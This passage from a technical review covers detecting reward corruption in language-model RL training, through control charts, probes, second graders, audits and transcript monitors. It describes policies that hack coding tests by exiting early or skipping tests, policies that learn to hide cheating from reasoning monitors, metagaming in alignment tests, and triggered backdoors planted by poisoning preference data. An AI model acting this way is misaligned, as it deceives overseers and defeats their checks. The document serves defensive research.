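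Changes to the tasks cause false alarms in the other direction. If the policy passes 70% of its current problems and a curriculum replaces a quarter of them with problems it passes 30% of the time, mean reward falls from 0.70 to 0.60. That drop is also five standard deviations, even though nothing is wrong. Adding a difficult new environment has the same effect.

Health statisticians have a similar problem when the expected number of cases depends on known factors. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated charts designed for an ARL0 (average run length before a false alarm) of 400. When the charts treated the changing baseline as constant, ARL0 fell to between about 267 and 296 in two of three cases and rose above 430 in the other. Adjusting for the known factors brought it back to within about 3 of 400. Training engineers can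 make similar adjustments for curriculum changes because they know when they make them, but they can't know in advance how quickly the policy will learn.

### Are the observations independent?

Successive values of mean reward come from almost the same policy, and many logs record smoothed values, so neighbouring values tend to be similar, which is called positive autocorrelation. This autocorrelation caused most of the roughly 300 false alarms per run that Saberi Khomami and Vassileva recorded on smoothed rewards.

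Suppose the mean is constant and the correlation between neighbouring values is φ = 0.5. A common way to estimate the standard deviation uses the differences between neighbours. Correlated neighbours differ less, so the estimate is only √(1 − φ), or 0.71, times the true value, and limits meant to be at ±3 standard deviations are at ±2.12. About one healthy value in 30 then falls outside the limits, instead of one in 370.

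An engineer can avoid this error by estimating the spread from all the baseline values together. A cumulative sum will still raise too many alarms, because high values tend to follow one another and the sum adds them up. Over a long stretch, the variance of a sum is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times its value for independent data. This factor is 3 at φ = 0.5 and 19 at φ = 0.9. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a study of climate monitoring for cultural heritage, also describes cumulative sums and moving averages as particularly sensitive to autocorrelation.

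Factories often get this wrong too. According to European University Viadrina's *Statistical Process Control*, in 1989 Alwan examined 235 datasets that were common textbook examples and found misplaced limits in about 85% of them. Neglected correlation caused nearly half of those errors.

Autocorrelation is the easiest of the three problems to fix, at least for a signal with a stable mean. Engineers can widen the limits until simulated healthy data give the ARL0 they want. They can also keep only every tenth observation, but Chang and Ghafariasl note that this makes the reaction ten times slower and doesn't always work.

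### Charting the errors of a forecast

Another remedy is to predict each value and chart the prediction error, called the residual. In the simplest version that Chang and Ghafariasl describe, the forecast for the next observation is the current exponentially weighted moving average. When the observation arrives, the engineer subtracts the forecast from it, charts the difference, and then updates the average.

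This handles steady learning well. With λ = 0.2, the forecast for the rising reward in the table settles 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 below the observations, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. The cumulative sum's allowance of 0.5 standard deviations absorbs this lag.

But the forecast also adapts to faults. If the reward suddenly falls by one standard deviation and stays there, the errors average 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 standard deviations as the forecast catches up. After 0.5 is subtracted from each, the fall adds at most 0.95 to a sum that must reach 5 to raise an alarm. With a fixed baseline and a stable signal, the same chart would detect the fault in about ten checks.

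More elaborate forecasts also adapt to a shift, which makes later forecast errors smaller and the shift harder to detect. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) derives this effect for a process in which each value depends on the previous one with coefficient φ. After a shift of size τ, the first error averages τ and every later one averages (1 − φ)τ. At φ = 0.9, the average error falls by nine tenths after one observation.

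Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, measured the loss of sensitivity by simulation. With ARL0 at about 500, an optimised moving average took 5.5 checks on average to detect a step of size 1.5 in independent data. At φ = 0.9, the same chart on forecast errors took 130 checks. A detector that looks for one large error followed by small ones cut the delay for a step of size 4 from 29 checks to 8, but was no faster for the step of 1.5. Forecast errors are therefore reasonable for catching an abrupt inversion, poor for catching a small fault, and almost useless against slow drift, because the forecast follows drift just as it follows learning.

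### Charts that build their own baseline

A self-starting chart updates its estimates of the mean and spread at every observation, so monitoring can begin after as few as three values. Lombard and Hawkins set out the calculation for a cumulative sum:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the first n − 1 observations.
2. Subtract that mean from observation n and divide by that standard deviation.
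3. Multiply by √((n − 1)/n) and find the probability of a smaller value under Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal and allows for the uncertainty of a short baseline.
4. Convert the probability to the corresponding standard normal value and add it to the cumulative sum in the usual way.

In the earlier worked example of the cumulative sum, the fourth value was 60.69, which is 2.14 standard deviations above the known mean. A self-starting chart compares that value only with the three before it (40.21, 56.21 and 51.24) and gives it a score of 0.94. As the baseline gains more values, the scores approach those of a chart with known parameters.

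For independent normal data with a stable mean, this method gives exactly the ARL0 of a chart with known parameters. Other researchers have objected that users with different early readings get different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the rates average out if the user collects new warm-up readings after every alarm, as the method requires. That is a good defence for a machine that runs for years, but a training run may have only one warm-up, and an unlucky one could affect the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

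A self-starting chart can handle an unknown baseline but not a moving one. It would treat steady learning as a fault, and a fault present at the start would become part of its baseline estimates. It also needs enough healthy data before the fault begins, a period that *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the chart's learning time. In a training run, it suits signals that should be stable but whose normal level is unknown, such as the share of answers the grader can't parse in a new environment.

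### One chart for each environment

Factories that make small batches of many products have a problem like that of a run with many environments. Their solution, the short-run chart, standardises each observation against its own product:

z_i = (x_i − T_i) / s_i

T_i is the target and s_i is the standard deviation for that product or group of products. In a mathematics environment with a target of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a reward of 0.82 gives z = 0.5. In a coding environment with a target of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a reward of 0.31 gives z = −2.

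Separate charts also remove the false alarms that come from changing the mix of tasks, since adding a hard environment doesn't alter the rewards in the others. They don't remove the trend within an environment. They also raise the overall false alarm rate, so 21 independent charts with an ARL0 of 370 each would together raise a false alarm about every 18 checks. Wider limits would correct this but delay detection somewhat.

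### Comparing with completed runs

If an engineer has records of earlier healthy runs, the natural baseline for a new run at step 300 is their mean reward at the same step. Suppose three earlier runs had mean rewards of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.63 at that point, and the new run has 0.50. The new run looks successful compared with its starting value of 0.40, but it is 0.10 below the median of the earlier runs.

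Saberi Khomami and Vassileva plotted their altered runs beside matched, unaltered runs. When they nearly inverted the reward, the curves separated quickly. When they changed only the colours that identified the landmarks, the difference was much harder to see, even though the change might have broken the agents' learned way of communicating.

Chang and Ghafariasl describe the factory equivalent, which uses data from similar earlier products to set limits for a new one. For training, this works only if the earlier runs closely resemble the new one. A different starting model, task mix or learning rate changes the expected curve, and a developer may train its largest model only once, with no comparable earlier run. The earlier runs could also share the new run's fault. Anthropic's error in exposing reasoning to graders affected at least three models, so the first two would have been a contaminated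 baseline for the third.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested control runs as a baseline for standard alarms. Kakati trained small image encoders, which turn images into numerical features, by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. The study did not involve rewards or reinforcement learning. A simulator produced the images from three known factors, and at each checkpoint Kakati measured how accurately a simple model could recover those factors from the features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, even though the training loss kept falling and most of the eleven monitored signals kept moving in the direction users consider better.

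The audit applied cumulative sums, exponentially weighted moving averages and the Page–Hinkley test to these signals. The Page–Hinkley test keeps a running total and raises an alarm when it moves far from its earlier minimum or maximum. Kakati set the thresholds using eight control runs with a different distribution of images. Each threshold was 10% above the highest value the detector reached in the relevant controls. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs (passes of 64,000 images each) of the start of the decline. Of the 41 test runs, 28 declined, but two of those declined too late to be scored fairly.

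The best combinations of signal and detector, chosen after seeing the results, raised timely alarms in 9 of the 26 remaining declines. One of them, based on the estimated dimension of the features, also raised alarms in six or seven of the 13 runs that didn't decline. Another had two false alarms in those runs. No detector applied to the training loss caught more than four declines in time.

Kakati first standardised each run against its own epochs 30 to 60. Seven of the 26 declines began in that window, so the baseline for those runs, which was meant to be healthy, included the fault. The second procedure took the change in a signal over ten epochs, subtracted the median change in the control runs at the same epoch, and divided by the controls' usual variability. For one signal, this greatly reduced false alarms while catching about as many declines. For the estimated dimension, the Page–Hinkley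 test caught more declines, but only in a group of runs where it also raised alarms in most of the healthy runs. The best result was still only 9 of the 26 declines caught.

Better baselines helped little here because most of the signals barely responded to the fault, or responded as if the encoder were improving. A modified version of one signal, which Kakati had computed by mistake, caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines with at most one false alarm when compared with the controls. But computing it required knowing how the simulator generated the images, and that information wouldn't be available in a real training run. Kakati also cautions that other detectors, or control runs with the same kind of images, might do better.

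### Charting something that should stay constant

The best reply to the argument is to monitor a signal that learning shouldn't change. An engineer can save a set of responses before training and send them through the live graders at regular intervals. Training doesn't change these responses, so their scores should change only if the grading does. The engineer can measure the grader's ordinary randomness before the run starts, which provides a healthy reference period. Repeated gradings are also close to independent. If the engineer knows the correct scores, the check can also reveal a fault present from step 1.

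When the policy is fixed, the rewards themselves can be monitored. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for this case. The test assumes that training has finished and checks whether the rewards of an unchanging agent, such as a robot's control program, have begun to fall.

The rewards within one of these agents' episodes (complete attempts at a task) are far from independent. In a simulated running task, the correlations lasted for hundreds of time steps, and the variance changed during the episode. But separate episodes are independent. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat an episode with T time steps as one observation with T components, and estimate its mean and covariance matrix Σ from recorded healthy episodes. Their test statistic is

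s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here X is the list of rewards and 1 is a list of ones. The test reports a deterioration when s falls below a threshold. The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to noisy time steps. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum has a standard deviation of about 10 and falls by 2, or 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by 1.0 standard deviations. Greenberg and Mannor prove that their test is optimal for normally distributed rewards that all fall by the same amount.

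To set the threshold, they use a bootstrap, which creates artificial data by resampling real data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the healthy record and join them into a long sequence. This preserves the correlations within each episode.
2. Run the test at every point where it would run in practice, and record the most extreme result.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the threshold so that 5% of the artificial healthy sequences raise an alarm.

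The sequences covered 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, which corresponds to an ARL0 of roughly 600 or 1,000 episodes. In all three simulated tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed.

Greenberg and Mannor then changed the environments, for example by increasing the penalty for movement or altering gravity. Their tests detected every increase in the movement penalty, usually within a few episodes, whereas the plain mean, cumulative sum and another standard test often missed them. In a pendulum task, the plain mean missed even a tripled penalty. The weighted test did badly when rewards rose slightly at its most heavily weighted time steps but fell at others, as happened with a longer pendulum. Running a related version alongside two standard tests fixed this with only a small loss of power elsewhere.

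The healthy record contained 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results in the running task. A language-model run can easily produce that many rollouts. But most rollouts receive a single reward at the end, so weighting within episodes can add little, and the bootstrap is the more useful part of the method.

During training, an engineer could meet the fixed-policy assumption by freezing a copy of the policy and periodically having it attempt the same set of tasks. The copy's rewards should stay in control however much the trained policy improves. This takes extra computation, and it can't reveal a flaw in the grader that only the newer policy's outputs trigger.

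## Which signals reveal which kind of corruption

A signal can reveal corruption only if the corruption changes its value. The candidate signals range from logs that every run already writes to human ratings that cost money each time, and none responds to every kind of corruption.

### The standard logs

The standard logs require no extra work, but most of them show corruption late. A full inversion of the reward reverses every advantage. On fresh rollouts with no KL penalty, this reverses the gradient at the first affected step but leaves its norm the same as it would have been with correct rewards. The training code calculates KL divergence, entropy and response length from the policy's outputs, so corrupted rewards can't affect them until the weights have changed. These metrics may well change later, because an inverted reward pushes a mostly correct policy away from its usual answers,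 but a new set of tasks could also change them.

Mean reward changes immediately if a fault changes the pass rate, and the change is easier to see when each environment has its own chart. But an inverted reward barely moves the mean when the pass rate is near 50%, and the mean rises when the policy finds an exploit, which can look like real improvement.

The share of zero-spread groups (those whose rollouts all received the same reward) can reveal random reward flips that barely change mean reward. Suppose each group has 16 rollouts, and 40% of groups have identical rewards because their problems are too easy or too hard. If a fault flips 8% of rewards at random, one of these groups stays uniform only if none of its 16 rewards flips, which has probability 0.92¹⁶, or 26%. The share of zero-spread groups therefore drops from 40% to about 11%. In a batch of 256 groups, that is about 75 fewer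 zero-spread groups, compared with ordinary variation of about 8. The same fault would lower mean reward by only 0.03 at a 70% pass rate.

If rewards were assigned by coin toss, the share would fall almost to zero, so this log can reveal a fault that a rising test score might hide. A grader that crashes and returns the same number for everything raises the share to 100%. But the share doesn't change if a fault inverts every reward, or every reward for one kind of task.

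### A second grader

An engineer can send a random sample of rollouts to another grader and compare its verdicts with the delivered rewards. Rescoring 200 of the 4,096 rollouts in a batch adds about 5% to the grading work if both graders do the same amount of work per rollout.

The plain rate of agreement is a poor statistic. At a 90% pass rate, suppose the live grader starts to pass half of all wrong answers. Agreement with a perfect second grader falls only from 100% to 95%, because wrong answers are rare. It is better to calculate

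J = (share passed by the live grader among rollouts that the second grader passes) − (share passed among rollouts that it fails)

This is an estimate of Youden's index, which determines how fast the policy learns from pass/fail rewards. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.5. It doesn't depend directly on the pass rate, and it reaches −1 under full inversion even at a 50% pass rate. When few rollouts fail, the second share will be very noisy unless the engineer oversamples failures.

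The second grader can be a frozen copy of the live one. A frozen copy detects an edited rubric, a wrong checkpoint or a sign error in later code. It detects faulty grader input only if its own input is taken separately from the original transcript, because otherwise both graders receive the same faulty text. It can't detect errors that the live grader has made since the start, because it shares them, or responses that fool both graders. If the live grader keeps learning during the run, some disagreement with the frozen copy is intended.

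An independent grader, built from a different model or a different method, can detect some of the shared errors. It takes more work to set up, and its scores differ from the live grader's even in a healthy run, so the engineer needs a baseline for J. If both graders have the same weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, their scores will still agree while the policy exploits it.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text without a second grader. For two responses with reward-model scores r₁ and r₂, they calculated

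S = −log( e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) )

A high S is meant to indicate that text is unlike the reward model's training data. When an English pair of summaries was compared with a pair translated into another language, S was higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time. This is a weak signal for a single pair, but an average over a few hundred pairs could be quite sensitive. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy learns to raise the reward model's scores, and S falls as they rise. Responses that exploit the reward model would therefore look increasingly similar to its training data. The reward model's confidence is no better as a warning, because it fell more slowly than accuracy on moderately unfamiliar responses.

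### Human ratings and behaviour tests

Fresh human ratings avoid the problem of two models sharing a blind spot. Raters compare two current responses to the same prompt without knowing their rewards, and the engineer counts how often they prefer the one with the higher delivered reward. The best reward model that Huang and colleagues trained agreed with people 69% of the time. At that rate, 100 comparisons should give about 69 agreements in a healthy run and 31 after a full inversion, with a standard deviation of less than 5, so 100 comparisons are enough to tell the two apart.

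Subtle faults take many comparisons to find this way. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 69% to 64%, with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 700 comparisons, so one check takes 23 hours at two minutes per comparison. Raters can also share the reward's flaw, as the GPT-2 labellers who favoured copying did. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but reading some of the highest-scoring rollouts as well helps to find exploits, since a successful exploit scores well.

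Held-out behaviour tests measure the policy on tasks or situations that are never used for training rewards. They reveal problems late, because the policy has to change before the test results do. But they can reveal a badly chosen reward, like the one behind GPT-4o's sycophancy, even when the pipeline delivered it without error.

Developers increasingly give this testing to a model that questions the policy and looks for odd behaviour, but these auditors can invent problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate models with hidden behaviours planted in their system prompts. Their first two rewards failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or assert conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by comparing pairs of investigations and making half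 the training targets harmless. The trained auditor matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark in which production auditing systems largely failed against models built to resist them.

A behaviour score could also change because the model has changed its guess about how it is supposed to behave in the test. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, and gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction. By the end of a capabilities-focused stage of reinforcement learning, some of this reasoning had become so elaborate that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested or trained.

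### Known-answer probes

A known-answer probe is a fixed item whose correct score or ranking is known. The engineer sends it through the live reward pipeline and checks whether the result matches.

Suppose each check uses 50 preference pairs drawn at random from a large bank, and a healthy reward model ranks 90% of the bank correctly. It gets 45 of the 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.1. A full inversion reduces the expected number to 5, which is 19 standard deviations lower, so one check is enough to detect it, whatever the policy's pass rate.

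A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is much harder to see. The expected number of correct rankings falls from 45 to 42.5, and 42 or 43 is an ordinary result for a healthy grader. A cumulative sum of wrong answers can find it:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + wrong answers − 6), with an alarm at 11 or more

A healthy grader makes 5 errors per check on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the fall, it averages 7.5. If seven checks give 8, 7, 5, 9, 8, 6 and 11 errors, the sum goes 2, 3, 2, 5, 7, 7, 12, and the chart raises an alarm at the seventh check. On average, this chart detects the fall in 7 to 8 checks and raises a false alarm about once in 480 checks. A chart that uses each check separately and raises an alarm at 12 or more errors takes about 16 checks to detect the fall and raises a false alarm more often, about once in 310 checks.

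With one check every ten steps, the cumulative sum takes about 75 training steps to detect the fall. More probes would shorten this delay. With 500 pairs per check, the same fall is 3.7 standard deviations and usually visible at once. In a run with 4,096 rollouts per step, scoring those 1,000 responses every ten steps would add about 2.4% to the grading, and the policy wouldn't have to generate anything.

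These figures assume that the results vary at random. If the engineer reuses the same 50 pairs and the reward model is deterministic, a healthy pipeline returns the same scores, apart from rounding differences. Any larger difference means that something in the pipeline has changed, even if every ranking is still correct. Probes also detect faults more reliably in a test program that should get every item right. If a fault flips 8% of its verdicts at random, 50 probes have a 98.5% chance of producing at least one error.

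Probes must pass through the same code as real rollouts. During the GPT-2 run with the sign error, the reward model would have ranked probes correctly if engineers had sent them to it directly, because the fault was in the code that used its scores. Probes should enter where a finished rollout would, with the same formatting, truncation and parsing, and the engineer should read the resulting reward just before the training code uses it. To test the advantage calculation too, the engineer can put a good and a bad response in one group and check that the good one gets the positive advantage. The code must then discard the group so that the policy doesn't train on it.

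Even so, probes only test the kinds of prompt they contain. Suppose a run has 21 equally common environments, with 50 probe pairs spread evenly over them, and a fault inverts the reward in one environment. Expected accuracy falls from 90% to about 86%, a drop that again takes several checks to detect. Giving every environment its own 50 pairs would expose the inversion at the first check. But accuracy doesn't change if the fault affects only medical questions within a general chat environment and the probes for that environment include none.

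Probes also become less representative of the policy's outputs as the policy changes. English probes, for instance, would have missed the loss of accuracy that LeVine and colleagues measured on translated responses. Engineers can add recent outputs with trusted labels, but they should keep the old probes too. If accuracy falls only on the new probes, the policy's outputs have probably moved beyond what the grader handles well. If it also falls on the old ones, the grading itself has changed.

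### Changing one part of the input

In an input-change test, engineers alter one part of what the grader receives for a stored rollout, then score it again. Some changes shouldn't affect the score, such as altering only the reasoning, as Redwood Research proposed, reversing the order in which a judge sees two responses, or changing the formatting.

Scoring the same rollout twice makes the test very sensitive. Suppose scores vary between rollouts with a standard deviation of 1.0, but the grader's repeated scores of the same rollout vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average difference over 100 matched pairs then has a standard error of 0.014. Comparing 100 altered rollouts with 100 different, unaltered ones would give a standard error of 0.14.

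The change to the reasoning must be one that could affect the grader's score. Replacing one bland paragraph with another may leave the score unchanged even if the grader would penalize any mention of cheating, so the test should include reasoning that states an intention to cheat, attached to the same innocent answer. An unchanged score still doesn't prove that the grader didn't receive the reasoning. An engineer can check this by putting a random string in the reasoning and searching the grader's input for it.

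Other changes should lower the reward substantially. An engineer can take a current response that passed and damage it, for example by deleting a necessary function or replacing the final answer with a wrong one. If the reward signal is inverted, the reward rises instead. The original and damaged responses form a pair with a known ranking, drawn from the newest policy outputs without a human rater, which partly solves the problem of stale probes. The test works best where damage is easy to define, as in code and mathematics. Deliberate damage is cruder than a strong policy's own mistakes, so a grader can pass this test and still miss subtle errors.

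### How many samples an audit needs

Sometimes the simplest check is to read what the grader received. If a fault affects a fraction p of rollouts and an auditor examines n random ones, the probability of finding at least one affected case is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 100 rollouts has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected by the reasoning exposure, which occurred in 8% of rollouts. For a fault in 0.01% of rollouts, the chance is only 1%. A 95% chance takes about 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of rollouts affected. That is 38 samples for the reasoning exposure and 30,000 for the rarer fault. An auditor who finds no sign of a fault in 100 samples can be 95% confident only that it affects less than about 3% of rollouts.

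An auditor who recognises only half of the affected cases they read still has a 98% chance of finding the 8% fault. The samples also have to come from the whole run. One hundred rollouts from five environments can't reveal a fault in the other sixteen, and Redwood Research notes that a representative sample may not exist until the first production run has used all the environments.

A large run produces 30,000 grader inputs in about seven steps. That is too many to read by hand, but a program can search them for a known marker in minutes. Human auditors can do better by choosing where to look. The small fault in Claude Opus 4.6 affected only requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. If such requests made up 0.1% of all rollouts, a fault in 0.01% of all rollouts would affect one in ten of them, and 30 samples from that group would probably include an example. Redwood suggests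 concentrating some audits on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. Targeting works only if auditors suspect the right group, so it should supplement random sampling.

### Does the reward favour an unintended trait?

A reward can also encourage an unintended trait, such as the creature words in OpenAI's models. To test for this, an engineer can compare the average rewards of outputs with and without the trait on the same task. Mixing tasks could mislead, because fantasy stories may both mention more goblins and score higher than answers to tax questions, which would link goblins to reward even if the grader were fair.

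If a fraction f of the outputs has the trait, the covariance between the trait and the advantage is

f(1 − f) × (mean advantage with the trait − mean advantage without it)

With a difference of 0.5, this is 0.005 when 1% of outputs have the trait and 0.045 when 10% have it. The trait therefore spreads slowly at first and then much faster, so it is hard to detect early if an engineer looks only at how common it is. The difference in advantage is present from the start, but measuring it for a rare trait takes many samples.

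Two groups published formal treatments of this kind of selection in late 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread with quantities that people can measure and dispute. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for scheming, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and tested it on several training pipelines and models.

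Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separately derive an exact formula for the change in a trait's average level T over one update:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the trait score of an output, and ω is the probability of that output after the update divided by its probability before. The second term measures changes in an output's trait score. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text alone, because a sycophantic answer stays sycophantic whichever model produced it. The same formula, known as the Price equation, describes natural selection in biology.

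For example, suppose four outputs each have probability 0.25 and the first two have the trait. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the values of ω are 1.20, 1.12, 0.88 and 0.80. The covariance between ω and the trait is 0.08, which equals the trait's rise from 50% of outputs to 58%.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with suggested answers in the prompts. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right half the time, one of three runs followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three did. Runs with mostly wrong suggestions, or none, didn't develop this habit. Averaged over runs, the formula's estimate of the change was within 0.016 of the direct measurement in every condition. In another experiment,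 on features inside a model, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

This accuracy is expected because the formula is an identity, and the experiments mostly test whether sampling estimates it well. The formula can't forecast a run because computing ω requires the updated model. The covariance with advantage is available before the update, but it leaves out how learning from one response changes the probability of others.

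The more important result for detecting corruption is that the habit spread under a correct reward. A trait can spread because the grader rewards it or because it tends to accompany good answers. Comparing rewards can't distinguish these causes, but an input-change test can. An engineer could replace "goblin" with "bug" in stored outputs and rescore them. If the reward falls, the grader is scoring the word itself. If it doesn't, the trait is probably spreading for another reason, and repairing the grader won't stop it. Both methods require someone to identify the trait first.

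### Models that read transcripts

A language model can read far more rollouts than people can, and it can look for misconduct in general instead of one named trait. OpenAI tested this while training what was then its most advanced model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in coding tasks where the policy had to make all the tests pass.

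The policy discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. Once Baker and colleagues knew about these hacks, they could find them with simple text searches and use the results to judge two monitors. One read the reasoning, actions and final output, and the other read only the actions and output.

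| | Reasoning and actions | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 93% | 40% |
| Skipped tests caught | 97% | 80% |
| Recall for both hacks together | 95% | 60% |
| Approximate precision | 77% | 81% |

Recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of flags that matched one of the two hacks. The precision figures are probably too low, because a flag for any other hack counted as an error. The recall figures are weak evidence about how well the monitor catches hacks that nobody has found. The monitor did flag some hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as extracting the reference solution from a compiled file that the environment's builders had failed to remove.

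Researchers noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them. The monitor flagged the skipped tests first, although Baker and colleagues think people would have found them soon after. OpenAI then patched the environments, and the rate of each hack dropped quickly. A recall of 60% might have been enough to raise an alarm about a widespread hack. If 1% of 4,096 rollouts contain a hack, the weaker monitor still flags about 25 of them at every step. Reading the reasoning matters more when hacks are rare, or when actions alone don't reveal them.

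This signal becomes less reliable if the policy learns from it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises a later experiment in which the company lowered a policy's reward whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The policy cheated less than an unpenalised one, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. That monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also read the actions might have caught more. Baker and colleagues add that even patching flagged environments could slightly favour hacks the monitor can't find, though they saw no evidence of this.

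By October 2026, researchers were treating this blindness as a normal risk of putting a monitor's verdict in the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, list policies that learned to impersonate the judge or to hack too subtly for it to notice. Their alternative confines what the policy learns from flagged rollouts to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This prevented hacks in their experiments, including some that the monitors had missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

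It is uncertain whether reasoning is still informative in the newest models, because reasoning was accidentally exposed to graders and OpenAI had difficulty interpreting late-stage metagaming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot, announced in November, that places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months. One of their tasks is to examine whether reasoning about subverting oversight would be detectable. The 95% figure covers only one monitor, one policy and two easily recognised hacks, and there are no newer measurements yet.

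### Matching signals to faults

In the table, partial inversion includes both random flips and inverted rewards on one kind of task. Misjudged outputs are those that the grader scores wrongly because the policy has changed, whether through drift or reward hacking. Poisoning can take any of these forms.

| Signal | Full inversion | Partial inversion | Changed grader | Misjudged outputs | Wrong grader input |
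|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per environment | Yes, unless near a 50% pass rate or present from the start | Only if large | If the change is abrupt | No, reward often rises | Rarely |
| Share of zero-spread groups | No | Random flips only | Sometimes | Rarely | If scores become constant |
| Frozen copy of the grader | Yes | Yes, with enough samples | Yes | No | If the copy gets the right input and scores differ |
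| Independent grader | Yes | Yes, with enough samples | Usually | Unless it shares the weakness | If scores differ |
| Fresh human ratings | Yes | With hundreds of ratings | With hundreds of ratings | Unless raters share the weakness | Slowly, if scores differ |
| Held-out behaviour tests | After the policy changes | If the tests cover the task | After the policy changes | If the tests cover the behaviour | Rarely |
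| Known-answer probes | In one check | If the probes cover the task | Yes | Only with recent outputs | If the fault changes a probe's score |
| Input-change tests | Yes, by damaging a good answer | If the samples cover the task | If sensitivity changes | Sometimes | If the grader reacts to the text |
| Reading random grader inputs | No | No | If the rubric is visible | Sometimes | Yes, with about 3/p samples |
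| Reward comparison for a trait | If quality is the trait | If the samples cover the task | For a named trait | For a named trait | For a named trait |
| Model reading transcripts | Indirectly | Indirectly | Rarely | Hacks visible in the text | Only if it reads the grader's input |

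## Poisoned feedback and corruption too small to see

Someone who poisons preference data or feedback can choose where the damage goes and keep it away from the metrics that engineers monitor. Accidental faults can be just as hard to see if they affect few rollouts or shift each reward only slightly. In both cases, the monitored signal changes by less than its ordinary noise.

### Before the run or during it

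If someone alters the preference data before developers train the reward model, the fault is present from the first step of the run, so the rewards contain no change point to detect. The evidence is in the data and the reward model, such as a labeller who disagrees with everyone else, or a reward model with low accuracy on trusted preference pairs about one topic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, leaves even less to monitor because it has no separate reward model and no rollouts to score.

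Each rating in live feedback comes with an account, a date and a conversation, so a monitor can look for signs of corruption over time, such as an account that suddenly rates hundreds of answers on one subject or a topic whose approval rate jumps. An attacker can avoid such sudden changes by spreading the ratings out. Developers may also collect ratings for weeks and then train on them as one batch, in which case the change point is in the feedback log, not in the training run.

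### Published experiments

Most published experiments use small open models. Many also use a trigger, a pattern in the prompt that switches on the altered behaviour.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma et al., 2024) tried to make 22 models mention a chosen brand, politician or political issue. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reversed preference labels to make models give harmful answers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) reversed labels only on pairs containing hate speech. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studied an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) added altered tasks to training runs with rule-based rewards.

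| Study | Data altered | Effect on the trained model | What the checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3% of pairs | With the trigger, mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model | Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2% of normal |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% of pairs | Harmful answers when the trigger was present | Data filters missed most altered pairs |
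| Entezami and Naseh | About 6% of pairs, all on one topic | A clean reward model scored its outputs differently | Reward-model accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% of 2,000 ratings | Chose a false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials | A general benchmark score went from 63.2% to 62.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | About 2% of tasks | Harmful answers when the trigger was present | Overall reward and entropy looked normal, and defences cut the effect by about 10% on average |

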